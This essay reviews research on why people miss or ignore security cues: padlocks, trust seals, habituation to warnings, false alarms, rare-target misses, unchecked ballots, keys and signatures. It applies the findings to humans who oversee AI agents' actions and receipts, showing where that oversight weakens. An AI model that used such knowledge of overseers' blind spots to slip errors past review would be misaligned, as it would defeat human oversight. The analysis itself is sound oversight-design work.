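Many people see the padlock and take it to mean much more than it does. This weakens an argument that a reader made beneath Patrick's commentary, that a mark that stops only 8% of people may still be worth having if it costs almost nothing. The argument would be good if the other 92% ignored the mark.

*It builds trust with the customers*, a study by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark at Google, surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the US about what the padlock means and let them choose several answers. Only 11% chose just the correct answer, a secure connection. Another 59% chose it along with incorrect answers, and the remaining 30% chose only incorrect ones. About half of respondents thought the padlock meant that entering data on the site was safe.

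Before that question, the respondents had looked at a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and judged whether to trust it. When the picture included the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with an order; without it, 50% did. Nobody had reacted to a missing padlock in the earlier experiments, but this survey had asked people to assess the shop's security. Even so, only about a quarter of those shown the picture without the padlock mentioned that it was missing, and 17% of them would have continued. Among those who didn't mention it, 61% would have continued, almost the same as the 63% among people who were shown the padlock and didn't mention it. The padlock appears to have had a large effect on people who paid attention to it and practically none on everyone else.

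People who paid attention to the padlock often drew the wrong conclusion from it. A padlock doesn't show whether a shop is honest, but among participants who mentioned it, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ma and others in which more people clicked on fraudulent links or entered passwords on fraudulent sites when they saw signs of HTTPS.

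More precise wording may not fix this. The respondents next saw Chrome's information panel, which states that the connection is secure. Among those who had missed the padlock, the share willing to continue with the order rose from 17% to 78%. They apparently used an accurate statement about the connection to judge the shop.

Banks encouraged the same mistake with their pictures. Schechter and colleagues quote Bank of America telling customers that if they recognised their picture, they would "know for sure" that they were on the real site, although an attacker could relay the picture to a fake site. One participant in their study dismissed the browser's full-page warning because the correct picture appeared afterwards. This was worse than having no picture, because the participant trusted it over the stronger evidence of the warning.

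In May 2023, Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that Chrome would replace the padlock that September with a symbol people associate with settings. When few sites had encrypted connections, the padlock marked the exceptions, but by 2023 more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used HTTPS, according to TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning*. Google also cited the 11% figure. In a passage that Search Engine Journal quotes, the company called the misunderstanding "not harmless" because nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) now had a padlock as well.

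### Seals that attracted worse sites

The padlock depended on a technical check, but Felt and colleagues found that UC Browser on iPhones displayed a green shield whether or not the connection was secure. Trust seals, which websites display to reassure visitors, fall between the two because their value depends on how strict the issuer is.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites that had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, with sites that didn't. SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites, provided the measure of trustworthiness. Its software entered a unique email address in each form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any programs on offer to check them for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal failed the tests, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

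Edelman derives a simple condition for a seal to be good news:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

The seal is a reason to trust a site more only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal (874 of 516,183), compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites (50 of 13,198). A visitor who knew these figures would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

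Economists call the mechanism adverse selection. Visitors learn to trust a seal by seeing it on reputable sites such as Microsoft's and eBay's. This makes the seal valuable to other sites, probably most of all to those with no good reputation of their own. A strict issuer would reject untrustworthy applicants, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own statements. An issuer that collects a fee for each seal and nothing for a refusal has little reason to investigate. Visitors are slow to notice that the seal has lost its meaning, so it stays worth buying. Edelman's historical figures fit this account. None of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 sites with it in January 2006 did.

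SiteAdvisor may not have been a neutral judge, since Edelman sat on its advisory board. Responding to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal, that every successful applicant had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The last point is fair, because the seal covered a site's privacy practices and placed no limits on junk mail or spyware. But this also means that the seal, like the padlock, could mislead visitors if they took a promise about privacy policies for a sign of a decent business. TRUSTe's claim of rigour was later thrown into doubt when the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. The FTC (2015) approved a final settlement that banned the company from misrepresenting its certification process.

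Stricter checks seem to have helped. BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal, examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of 287 sites with its seal failed SiteAdvisor's tests, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 seals, and later stopped accepting new applicants.

### Badges for someone whose job is to look

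A "verified" badge on an agent's action would have many of these problems. The agent that buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day can have a valid receipt, so the purchase would get a badge based on that receipt, just as phishing sites get padlocks. If nearly every action has a badge, the overseer learns very little from seeing one. A more exact label may not help much, since the responses to Chrome's information panel suggest that even "record unaltered" might reassure people about the purchase. If operators pay for badges and choose who issues them, the issuers will have the same incentives as TRUSTe.

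People may not notice that a badge is missing, even if it normally appears beside the approval button. The bank's picture was directly above the password box, and most people still logged in without it. An agent's screen can show many actions together, so one action without a tick in a list of thirty may stand out more than a missing picture on a single page. None of these studies tested that.

The main reason to expect better results from overseers is that they are supposed to look, whereas the bank customers wanted to read their balance and security was at most a side concern. The best evidence on people with a duty to look is an experiment by Herzberg and Margulies, described by Lee and Bauer. Computer science students used a website to submit coursework, some of them hundreds of times, and could earn bonus marks for spotting fake login pages. With only a security picture to go by, they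 detected about 60% of the fakes. These students knew more about computers than most people, and the researchers had excluded the 26% who made no attempt to find attacks in the first two semesters. If a similar share of students were added back and counted as missing every fake, the rate could be as low as 44%. That is still much higher than the 8% of bank customers who reacted to a missing picture, or the 27% in Lee and Bauer's study.

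Weaker encouragement did little. The role players who heard that security mattered were no more careful than the others. In the Firefox study, nine of the 14 people who heard that a site's authenticity was of interest noticed the larger mark, compared with six of the 14 who didn't. That difference could easily be chance. The students, by contrast, had a specific thing to look for, knew that attacks would come, and gained something by finding them. A professional reviewer of an agent's payments might work under similar conditions. Someone who has asked an agent to book a flight mostly wants the flight, and will probably carry on when a badge is missing, as the bank customers did when their picture was missing.

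## Why do people stop reading warnings?

An active warning is much harder to miss than a padlock, and a full-page one stopped nearly half of the bank customers in Schechter's experiment. Researchers have found several reasons why such warnings can lose their effect when people see them often. Habituation weakens attention to any repeated warning, whether or not it is accurate. People also learn from false alarms that a warning is usually wrong. And when real problems are rare, people who are looking for them miss a larger share. People often call all of this "warning fatigue", but a fix for one cause may do nothing for the others. For example, a new design might win back some attention, but it won't make the warnings more accurate.

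### Habituation

According to the standard theory of habituation, people form a mental model of something when they first see it. If they see it again and it matches the model, they respond less, without deciding to.

Anderson, Vance and others used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to measure how 25 people responded to repeated pictures of security warnings and of ordinary software. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) quotes their main result, a "dramatic drop" in activity in the visual areas at the second showing, with further decreases after that. Korka and colleagues report that the response fell more for the warnings than for the ordinary software. The participants only looked at pictures, so they can't have learned from experience that these warnings were false.

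Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 15 people over a working week in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Each day the participants spent about half an hour in a brain scanner looking at 260 pictures for three seconds each, including 40 different warnings, each shown four times a day. An eye tracker counted how many points on each picture they looked at, and the average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. The researchers' estimates imply that people lost about 0.76 of a point over a day's four showings and regained about 0.37 by the next morning. The brain scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth.

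Nobody sees 260 such pictures a day in ordinary life, and the participants only had to judge how serious each warning was. The same researchers therefore ran a three-week field experiment in which 102 students installed and ranked three Android apps each weekday on their own phones, using a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students to refuse any app whose permissions would let it charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on this before they started. They saw about five warnings a day, and more than a third listed a forbidden permission.

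At first the students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After about 70 warnings each, those whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%. They seem to have remembered which permissions were dangerous, because students in the experiment still rated their concern about those permissions at 6 out of 7 on average.

Habituation may not explain the whole fall. The apps were safe, so students who installed a forbidden one saw nothing bad happen and may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. They may also have got tired of looking for replacements. But another group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, had the same reasons to become careless and still refused 76% of forbidden apps at the end. The gap of 21 percentage points between the groups is hard to explain except by attention. The students also refused more forbidden apps after a day or more without warnings, though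 this result is only just significant on a one-sided test.

Habituated people can miss a change in a message's content. In an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, which Vance and colleagues describe, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a later experiment, showing the box more often cut the share of people who noticed to a third. This is worrying for approval prompts because they tend to keep the same layout while the supplier, the amount or the file changes.

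Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and an fMRI study in which people who got used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings. This can happen even when people consciously know the difference, but less so if the warnings look different or require a different kind of response. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of about 40,000 Android users who received nearly 26 notifications a day on average. Someone who gets that many may already be partly habituated to a new warning the first time they see it.

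### False alarms

People who ignore a warning because it is usually wrong are often making a sensible judgement. Browsers' certificate warnings are the classic example. A browser shows one if a site's certificate has expired, belongs to a different address, or comes from an issuer the browser doesn't recognise. An attacker who intercepts the connection can cause these errors, but so can an administrator who forgets to renew a certificate, and the browser usually can't distinguish the two.

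*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) studied how people respond to certificate warnings, and *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) summarises the results. About 20% of the thousand most popular sites with encrypted connections produced a false warning because they were set up incorrectly. In a laboratory, 100 people met a certificate warning while looking up information on websites, including their own bank's and a university library's. The table shows how many continued past it.

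| Browser | Bank | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

People were only slightly more careful with their bank than with a library catalogue, although an attacker could do far more damage at the bank. Some remembered how they had responded to earlier warnings and did the same again, even when the risk was different. In a separate survey of 409 people, fewer than half had said they would continue past a warning.

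These results are consistent with learning from false alarms, but they don't rule out other causes. Every participant had years of experience with certificate warnings, and the researchers had no comparison group whose past warnings had been accurate. The laboratory setting also mattered. When Sotirakopoulos and others repeated the study, more than 40% of all participants said the setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In that study, 72% of people using Internet Explorer 7 continued to their bank, compared with 36% of the own-account group in Schechter's experiment, who saw the same warning. Laboratory results for this one warning on banking sites range from 36% to 90%, so they are a poor guide to how often people ignore it at home.

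### Rare targets

An overseer who has to approve every action is mostly searching for a few wrong actions among many right ones, rather than responding to warnings. People are bad at this search even when nobody has misled them.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare, using pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and his colleagues suggested that people give up each search sooner after a long run of correct "nothing here" answers.

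*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people miss fewer rare targets when they can correct their last answer. Twenty people searched pictures of everyday objects for a tool, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, misses rose from 10% when half the pictures contained a tool to 31% when only 2% did. With it, they rose from 4% to 10%, which was not a significant change. People had often noticed the tool just after pressing "absent". In a fast task, then, many misses come from pressing the wrong key, and an undo button lets people correct them, but it can't recall a payment that has already gone out.

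Fleck and Mitroff expected radiologists to be less vulnerable because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with the extra cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists should have been more careful in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

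Researchers separate two possible explanations for such misses. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well someone tells targets from everything else, and the criterion (c) measures how much evidence they want before saying "target":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. In the mammogram study, the radiologists' false-alarm rate was 27% when cancer was common and 20% when it was rare. With those rates, c rises from −0.28 to 0.16, so the radiologists needed stronger evidence to report cancer when it was rare. Sensitivity falls from about 1.8 to 1.4, but with only 50 cancers this could easily be chance.

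The wider evidence favours a shift in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion but no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller than the average, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results. The shift was also larger when people were told after each answer whether they were right, and in some realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with this feedback. Overseers of agents rarely get immediate feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them than for people in a typical laboratory study. But in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 participants received no feedback and still missed more targets when only 10%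 of the pictures contained one. The researchers occasionally asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else, and in most analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect.

A particular kind of mistake can be much rarer than mistakes in general, and rare things are easier to miss. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data on millions of searches from a phone game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer could similarly become good at catching an agent's common errors and still miss most of the rare ones, such as payments to the wrong supplier.

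### Warnings that most people heeded

By 2013, many security experts thought people would click through almost any warning. Akhawe and Felt checked this against more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to users who shared their data, mostly in May and June of that year. These were full-page warnings about malware, phishing sites, and certificate errors. The table gives the share that users clicked through.

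| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Except for Chrome's certificate warning, people who shared data with browser makers ignored warnings at low rates, which is strong evidence against the idea that people inevitably ignore them. The general public's rates could be even lower, because people who share such data may be more relaxed about risk than others.

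Accuracy is probably the main reason for the difference within each browser. The malware and phishing warnings came from Google's list of dangerous sites and were almost all correct, while certificate warnings were often false alarms. The difference in repetition was much smaller. Dividing the number of warnings in Chrome by the number of browsers that displayed them gives about 3.7 certificate warnings per browser over the month, compared with 2.8 malware warnings. Some people saw far more than these averages, but one extra warning a month seems unlikely to have tripled the rate at which people clicked through.

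People may also ignore a correct warning because it looks like a false alarm. The share of Chrome's malware warnings that people clicked through varied from week to week between 11% and 25%, while Firefox's rate hardly changed. Akhawe and Felt suggest that this happened because Chrome blocked a whole page if any part of it, such as an advertisement, came from a site listed as malicious. Firefox silently blocked the dangerous part and displayed the rest. Chrome users who saw a malware warning on a site they trusted might therefore not have believed it.

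False alarms can't fully explain why Chrome's rate of ignored certificate warnings was twice Firefox's, since both browsers had the same problem. Part of the gap arose because Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone heeds the warning on one site but ignores it on another, which they visit nine times. Firefox would show two warnings and record a rate of 50%, while Chrome would show ten and record 90% for the same behavior. Chrome also didn't let people past errors on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures left out some of the warnings people would have been most likely to heed. This omission could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. Firefox's warning, which had a picture of a policeman, may also have been more frightening.

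The number of clicks needed to continue probably mattered less. For certificate errors, Firefox required three clicks and Chrome one. For malware and phishing warnings, Firefox required one and Chrome two, but Chrome's click-through rates were still higher. Akhawe and Felt think people make one decision when they see a warning and then click as many times as they need to.

Some of the gap may have been fatigue from Chrome's repeated questions. The most common certificate error in Chrome was an unrecognised issuer. It accounted for 56% of certificate errors, and people clicked through 82% of these warnings. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and people clicked through 57% of those warnings. People also clicked through the more common error faster. Akhawe and Felt take these differences as a sign of fatigue, but they also cite the difference in click-through rates as evidence that people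 were reading the explanation of the error. Both could be true, and data like these can't separate them. In either case, nearly half of those who continued past a Chrome certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds.

Technical skill didn't seem to help. Among Firefox users, people on Linux, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows. The Linux users may have been confident they could protect themselves. Programmers who oversee coding agents could be similarly confident.

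### When a message about an agent should keep its effect

In these studies, messages lost their effect when they appeared often, always looked the same, resembled routine notifications, or usually turned out not to matter. A prompt that appears before each of an agent's actions could easily have all of these faults. The overseer would also be looking for rare errors, often while rushed and distracted.

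Whether people keep reading warnings depends largely on what share of them matter. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 actions were wrong. If every action produces a prompt, 1% of the prompts matter. If software checks the actions first and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, the overseer sees about 58 alerts, of which 14% matter. If it flags only 0.1% of the right ones, the overseer sees about nine alerts, of which eight matter. An alert in this last design is close to a phishing warning, and most people would probably read it, especially if it looked unlike the agent's routine messages and gave its reason on the first screen. The software would still miss two wrong actions, and someone who relied on the alerts might not look for those.

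Rare warnings are helpful because people have less chance to get used to them. Rare errors are a problem mainly when a person has to find them in a stream of messages that all look alike.

A forged receipt would fail its check and trigger an alert, but an expired key, a software update, or two programs that put the same fields in a different order might also trigger one. If these harmless causes are much more common than forgery, as they were with website certificates, overseers will learn to click through the alert, and they will probably do the same when a receipt is forged.

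## Do people check a receipt when the checking is left to them?

A raw receipt does nothing until someone decides to check it, whereas a warning appears automatically. Several earlier systems also relied on people choosing to check. They gave voters, messaging app users, programmers and cryptocurrency managers something to verify, but most of these people seem not to have verified it, some for good reasons.

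### Printed ballots

In parts of the United States, voters choose candidates on a touch screen, and a machine called a ballot marking device prints their choices on paper. The voter then takes the paper to a scanner, which counts the vote. If malicious software prints the wrong name, a recount of the paper will count the wrong vote again. The voter has to catch the error because nobody else knows which name should be on the paper, just as nobody but the user knows which ticket an agent should have bought.

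For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They modified real voting machines to change one of the 13 contests on every printout. The 241 participants thought the study was about the usability of a new machine. An observer recorded whether each participant examined the printout for at least two seconds.

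| What voters received | Voters | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing, a statement that the paper was the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
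| A list of candidates to vote for, then the statement | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, then the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Many people looked at their printed ballot without really checking it. Nearly everyone who was told that the paper was the official record looked at it, but only 16% reported the error. People who noticed an error took an average of about two minutes between printing and submitting the ballot, compared with 43 seconds for the others. When a poll worker asked one participant about reviewing the printout, the participant replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

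Giving participants a list of candidates to vote for helped most, but the groups given lists were small, and the researchers had chosen the candidates at random. Participants may have checked carefully because they were following instructions to vote for people they didn't know. Only one of the eight who didn't follow the list noticed the error.

Voters can find errors on their printed ballots when they are required to check. Kortum (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, describes an experiment in which people had to compare their ballots with a list, and they made four mistakes in 1,440 contests. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, concluded that voters mostly can verify their ballots but mostly don't.

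There is some evidence that people don't check much more in a real election than in a mock one, even though they might take it more seriously. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes observations by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks at a real polling place. Half the voters didn't inspect their printouts, and the other half spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests.

Officials could do some of the checking. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, argues that officials can audit the machines well enough to gain confidence in them, but Bernhard and colleagues say that testing before or during an election can't rule out this kind of attack.

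### Keys in encrypted messaging

WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient should be able to read them. But the company's server tells each phone which key belongs to the other person. A hacked or malicious server could supply its own key instead, read every message, and pass it on. According to *Secure Messaging Authentication Ceremonies Are Broken* (Herzberg, Leibowitz and colleagues, 2021), users remain vulnerable to this attack unless they complete a manual check, usually by comparing a long number on the two phones or scanning a code.

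In *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues asked pairs of friends to send a credit card number using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. They told the first 12 pairs about possible threats, and asked them to make sure they were talking to each other and that nobody else could read the messages. The success rate across the three apps was 14%, and only two of the pairs ever found and completed the comparison of encryption keys. The others made video calls or asked questions that only their friend could answer. These are sensible ways to identify a friend, but they wouldn't reveal a server secretly relaying the conversation.

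Another 24 pairs first read slides explaining that they needed to compare keys. Their success rate was 79%, ranging from 63% on Messenger to 96% on Viber, which started a phone call and displayed the key during it. The pairs still took about three minutes on average to find the comparison and almost eight more to complete it. Many complained about the key's length, and some took shortcuts.

Herzberg and Leibowitz found similar results in an earlier study, summarised by Vaziripour and colleagues. Herzberg and Leibowitz taught 39 people about encryption and asked them to check keys in WhatsApp, Viber, Telegram and Signal. Most failed on the first attempt, and about three-quarters succeeded after more instruction. Technical knowledge isn't enough either. In a study of Signal by Schröder and others, only seven of 28 computer science students managed to verify the other person.

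Most people probably check less often in daily life than in these studies, where researchers asked them to. Completing a comparison is also easier than catching an attack. Vaziripour and colleagues measured how many people finished the comparison, which doesn't show how many would have noticed that two keys differed. Haring, Tiefenau and colleagues (2024) point out the same gap in research on another method, verifying keys through social media accounts. An earlier study found that method very usable but never tested it under attack.

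### Signed software packages

Python programmers share code through a registry called the Python Package Index (PyPI). For years, authors could sign their files with PGP, a system for encryption and signatures. Anyone who downloaded a file could check its signature, but had to find the author's public key elsewhere.

In 2023 the security engineer William Woodruff audited three years of PGP signatures on PyPI. Package authors had uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 keys. Around 30% of the keys were not on the major public servers where people look for them, and nearly half of the rest had expired or had other faults. Only 36% of the keys could support a meaningful check, and they covered at most 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period. PyPI then stopped supporting the signatures, and *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) gives the audit's results as the reason.

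The audit shows how many signatures people could have checked, but nobody seems to have counted how many they checked. *PyPI and GPG Signatures* (Warsaw, 2016) quotes an email from Stufft, who knew of only one tool that checked PyPI's signatures, which belonged to the Linux distribution Debian. When a check failed, Debian's packagers often turned it off or accepted the new key. Others valued the signatures. In the discussion thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a contributor to the OpenStack software project explained that redistributors could use the project's signatures to detect tampering.

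Compulsory signing produces far more signatures, but many of them fail verification. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared PyPI with Maven Central, a registry for Java code that has required signatures since 2005. In 2023, 97.1% of Maven's files had signatures, and 72.9% of those signatures were valid. On PyPI the figures were 0.2% and 48.4%. Almost all the failures involved public keys that were missing, expired, revoked or otherwise faulty. Some of the expired keys had expired before the author signed the file, and others expired afterwards.

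If many people had been checking signatures, package authors would probably have heard complaints and fixed their keys. With so many harmless failures, a forged signature would look like another false alarm. Sigstore announced that PyPI has since adopted a replacement, which software produces by default for some projects.

### Unreadable transactions

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept funds in a wallet that needed approval from at least three people for each transaction, according to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. In February 2025, thieves altered the web page the approvers used. The page showed a routine transfer, but the approvers were approving a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion.

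The approvers also had a separate hardware device for confirming the transaction. An analyst interviewed by Communications of the ACM said they approved it without verifying the full details on the device. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) argues that they couldn't see what they were signing, partly because of "blind signing", in which users approve data that the device can't display in readable form.

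The analyst's account suggests that Bybit needed more careful people, while Trail of Bits' account suggests that it needed better displays. Trail of Bits' account seems more useful, since even a careful person can't check data they can't read. Requiring several approvals also added little protection because all the approvers relied on the same altered page.

### When a check is worth the time

People who skip checks may look careless, but Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring security advice is often rational. Following advice is worthwhile only if

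cost of following it < Δp × H

where Δp is the reduction in a person's chance of harm and H is the size of the harm. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year and costs each victim ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so even advice that prevented every attack would have to take less than a second a day.

Herley estimated that phishing affected 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much. People who write security advice tend to think about the worst case, in which someone loses their savings. Most users never experience that, and US banks generally refunded those who did.

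Herley's argument has some weak points. Phishing may have been rare partly because some people were careful, and it might become more profitable if everyone stopped being careful. Averages are also a poor guide for someone with much more to lose, and Herley acknowledges that data on actual harm are scarce. But the basic point still applies to receipts: checking one can be useful and still take more time than it is worth.

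Suppose an overseer receives 200 receipts a day and takes 20 seconds to check each one. That takes 67 minutes. If the overseer's time is worth $30 an hour, each check costs about 17 cents and a day of checking costs $33. A check pays when

q × k × L > c

where q is the share of receipts that would reveal a wrong action, k is the chance that someone who checks such a receipt catches the problem, L is the loss they can still prevent, and c is the cost of the check.

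If one receipt in 10,000 would reveal a wrong action and the loss is $200, the expected loss per unchecked receipt is 2 cents. Even a check that catches every problem is therefore worth less than the 17 cents it costs. An overseer who checks 200 receipts a day and catches 80% of the problems would spend $33 a day to avoid an expected $3.20 in losses, so they would be right to stop checking.

Under the same assumptions, checking does save more than it costs for actions that could lose more than about $2,080. If five of the day's receipts are for $5,000 payments, checking only those takes 100 seconds, costs 83 cents and saves $2 on average. For $200 actions, checking is worthwhile if more than about one receipt in 960 would reveal a problem.

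If the receipt arrives after a non-refundable purchase, the loss that a check can prevent (L) may be close to zero. With $1.46 billion at stake, a check that catches 80% of thefts would be worth more than $1,000 even if the chance of theft were one in a million. But if the device displays unreadable data, the catch rate (k) is close to zero, and so is the value of the check.

People do seem to weigh effort against risk in roughly this way. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, gave 150 online workers a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. They told each worker the chance of being hacked and how much entering a code sent to their phone at each login would protect them. More than half of the workers made the choice with the higher expected value, and workers chose better when the risk was higher. But they tended to stick with their first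 choice. Overseers rarely know the odds, and if they start by giving an agent unimportant work, they may get used to not checking and still not check when the work becomes more important.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model the decision more formally. A worker can do a task alone, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. If they delegate, the gain from putting effort s into checking is

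(1 − p<sub>a</sub>) × [(b + ℓ) × p<sub>w</sub> − C<sub>w</sub>] × φ(s) − C<sub>v</sub>(s)

Here p<sub>a</sub> is the AI's chance of success and p<sub>w</sub> is the worker's. The worker gains b from success and loses ℓ from failure. C<sub>w</sub> is the cost of redoing the task, φ(s) is the chance of detecting an error, and C<sub>v</sub>(s) is the cost of checking. The worker checks only if the benefit of the first bit of effort exceeds its cost.

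The gain from checking depends on the AI's error rate, 1 − p<sub>a</sub>, so checking becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 95%, its error rate falls from 35% to 5%. If checking was barely worthwhile for a worker at 65%, the worker would have to detect errors seven times as efficiently for it to stay worthwhile at 95%.

An employer usually loses more from a failure than the worker does, so workers may rationally skip checks that the employer would want. In the model, rewarding checks that the employer can observe makes more workers do them.

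Easier checking can also make outcomes worse. A slight improvement may lead a worker to delegate a task they used to do themselves, even though they would still miss too many errors for the employer to benefit. Receipts could have this effect on payments that people now make themselves, though the researchers haven't tested the prediction on real workers.

### How many people need to check

A shared system can be safe even if most people never check it. Suppose someone has altered a share q of the records, and a person who checks an altered record notices with probability k. If n people each check a random record independently, the chance that at least one of them finds an alteration is

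1 − (1 − qk)<sup>n</sup>

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − qk), which is roughly 3 / (qk) when qk is small. The table gives the number of checks required. Its lowest catch rate is 6.6%, the share of unprompted voters who reported an error.

| Share of records altered | Catch rate 6.6% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 453 | 59 | 29 |
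| 1% | 4,538 | 598 | 299 |

In a system with a million users, even inattentive checkers could expose altered records. If 1% of users each checked one record and were no better than the voters at noticing changes, they would have a 99.9% chance of exposing changes to 1% of the records. A few paid checkers with a reliable tool could do the same job for much less. At 17 cents a check, 299 checks cost about $50, while a million users checking one receipt each would cost about $167,000. Paying checkers makes sense because the benefit goes mostly to other people and few users would have much reason to volunteer.

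The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, which the approvals at Bybit were not. It also assumes that the attacker can't predict who will check. Bernhard and colleagues warn that an attacker could target voters who are less likely to catch an error, such as those who use large text or audio ballots.

People who notice a problem also have to convince others that it is real. With 44 altered ballots, there is a 95% chance that at least one voter complains, but officials can't tell whether the machine changed the vote or the voter misremembered it. In Bernhard's exit survey, five of the 44 participants who mentioned a change thought they might have made the mistake themselves.

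Officials would therefore wait for more complaints, and an attack might not produce enough. If voters catch 6.6% of errors, an attacker could reverse an election with a 0.5% margin while fewer than one voter in 5,000 complained. If officials investigated only after one voter in 1,000 had complained, voters would have to catch about 29% of errors to trigger an investigation. If officials required complaints from one voter in 100 before rerunning the election, voters would have to catch 80%.

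Transparency logs have an advantage here because it may be enough for one person to discover a problem. If a log's keeper signs two top hashes that can't both be right, anyone can confirm the contradiction.

### One person's purchase

Random checks by other people do little to help someone whose agent bought a ticket for the 15th instead of the 14th. If that purchase is one of a million in a log, they would need to make about three million checks to have a 95% chance of opening its receipt, or 950,000 if they never checked the same receipt twice. Even then, they wouldn't know which date the buyer wanted, so only the buyer could notice the error.

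Messaging has the same limit. If a server replaced everyone's keys, a few pairs of friends who compared theirs could expose it, but their checks wouldn't help if the server attacked only one other pair.

One user's check can help others when the same fault affects many people. Suppose a fault makes an agent choose the wrong date for 1% of its users. If about 600 users each checked one booking against their request, and half of those with a wrong date noticed, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them found the error. The operator could then fix the fault for later customers, but customers who already had the wrong ticket would still have to deal with the airline.

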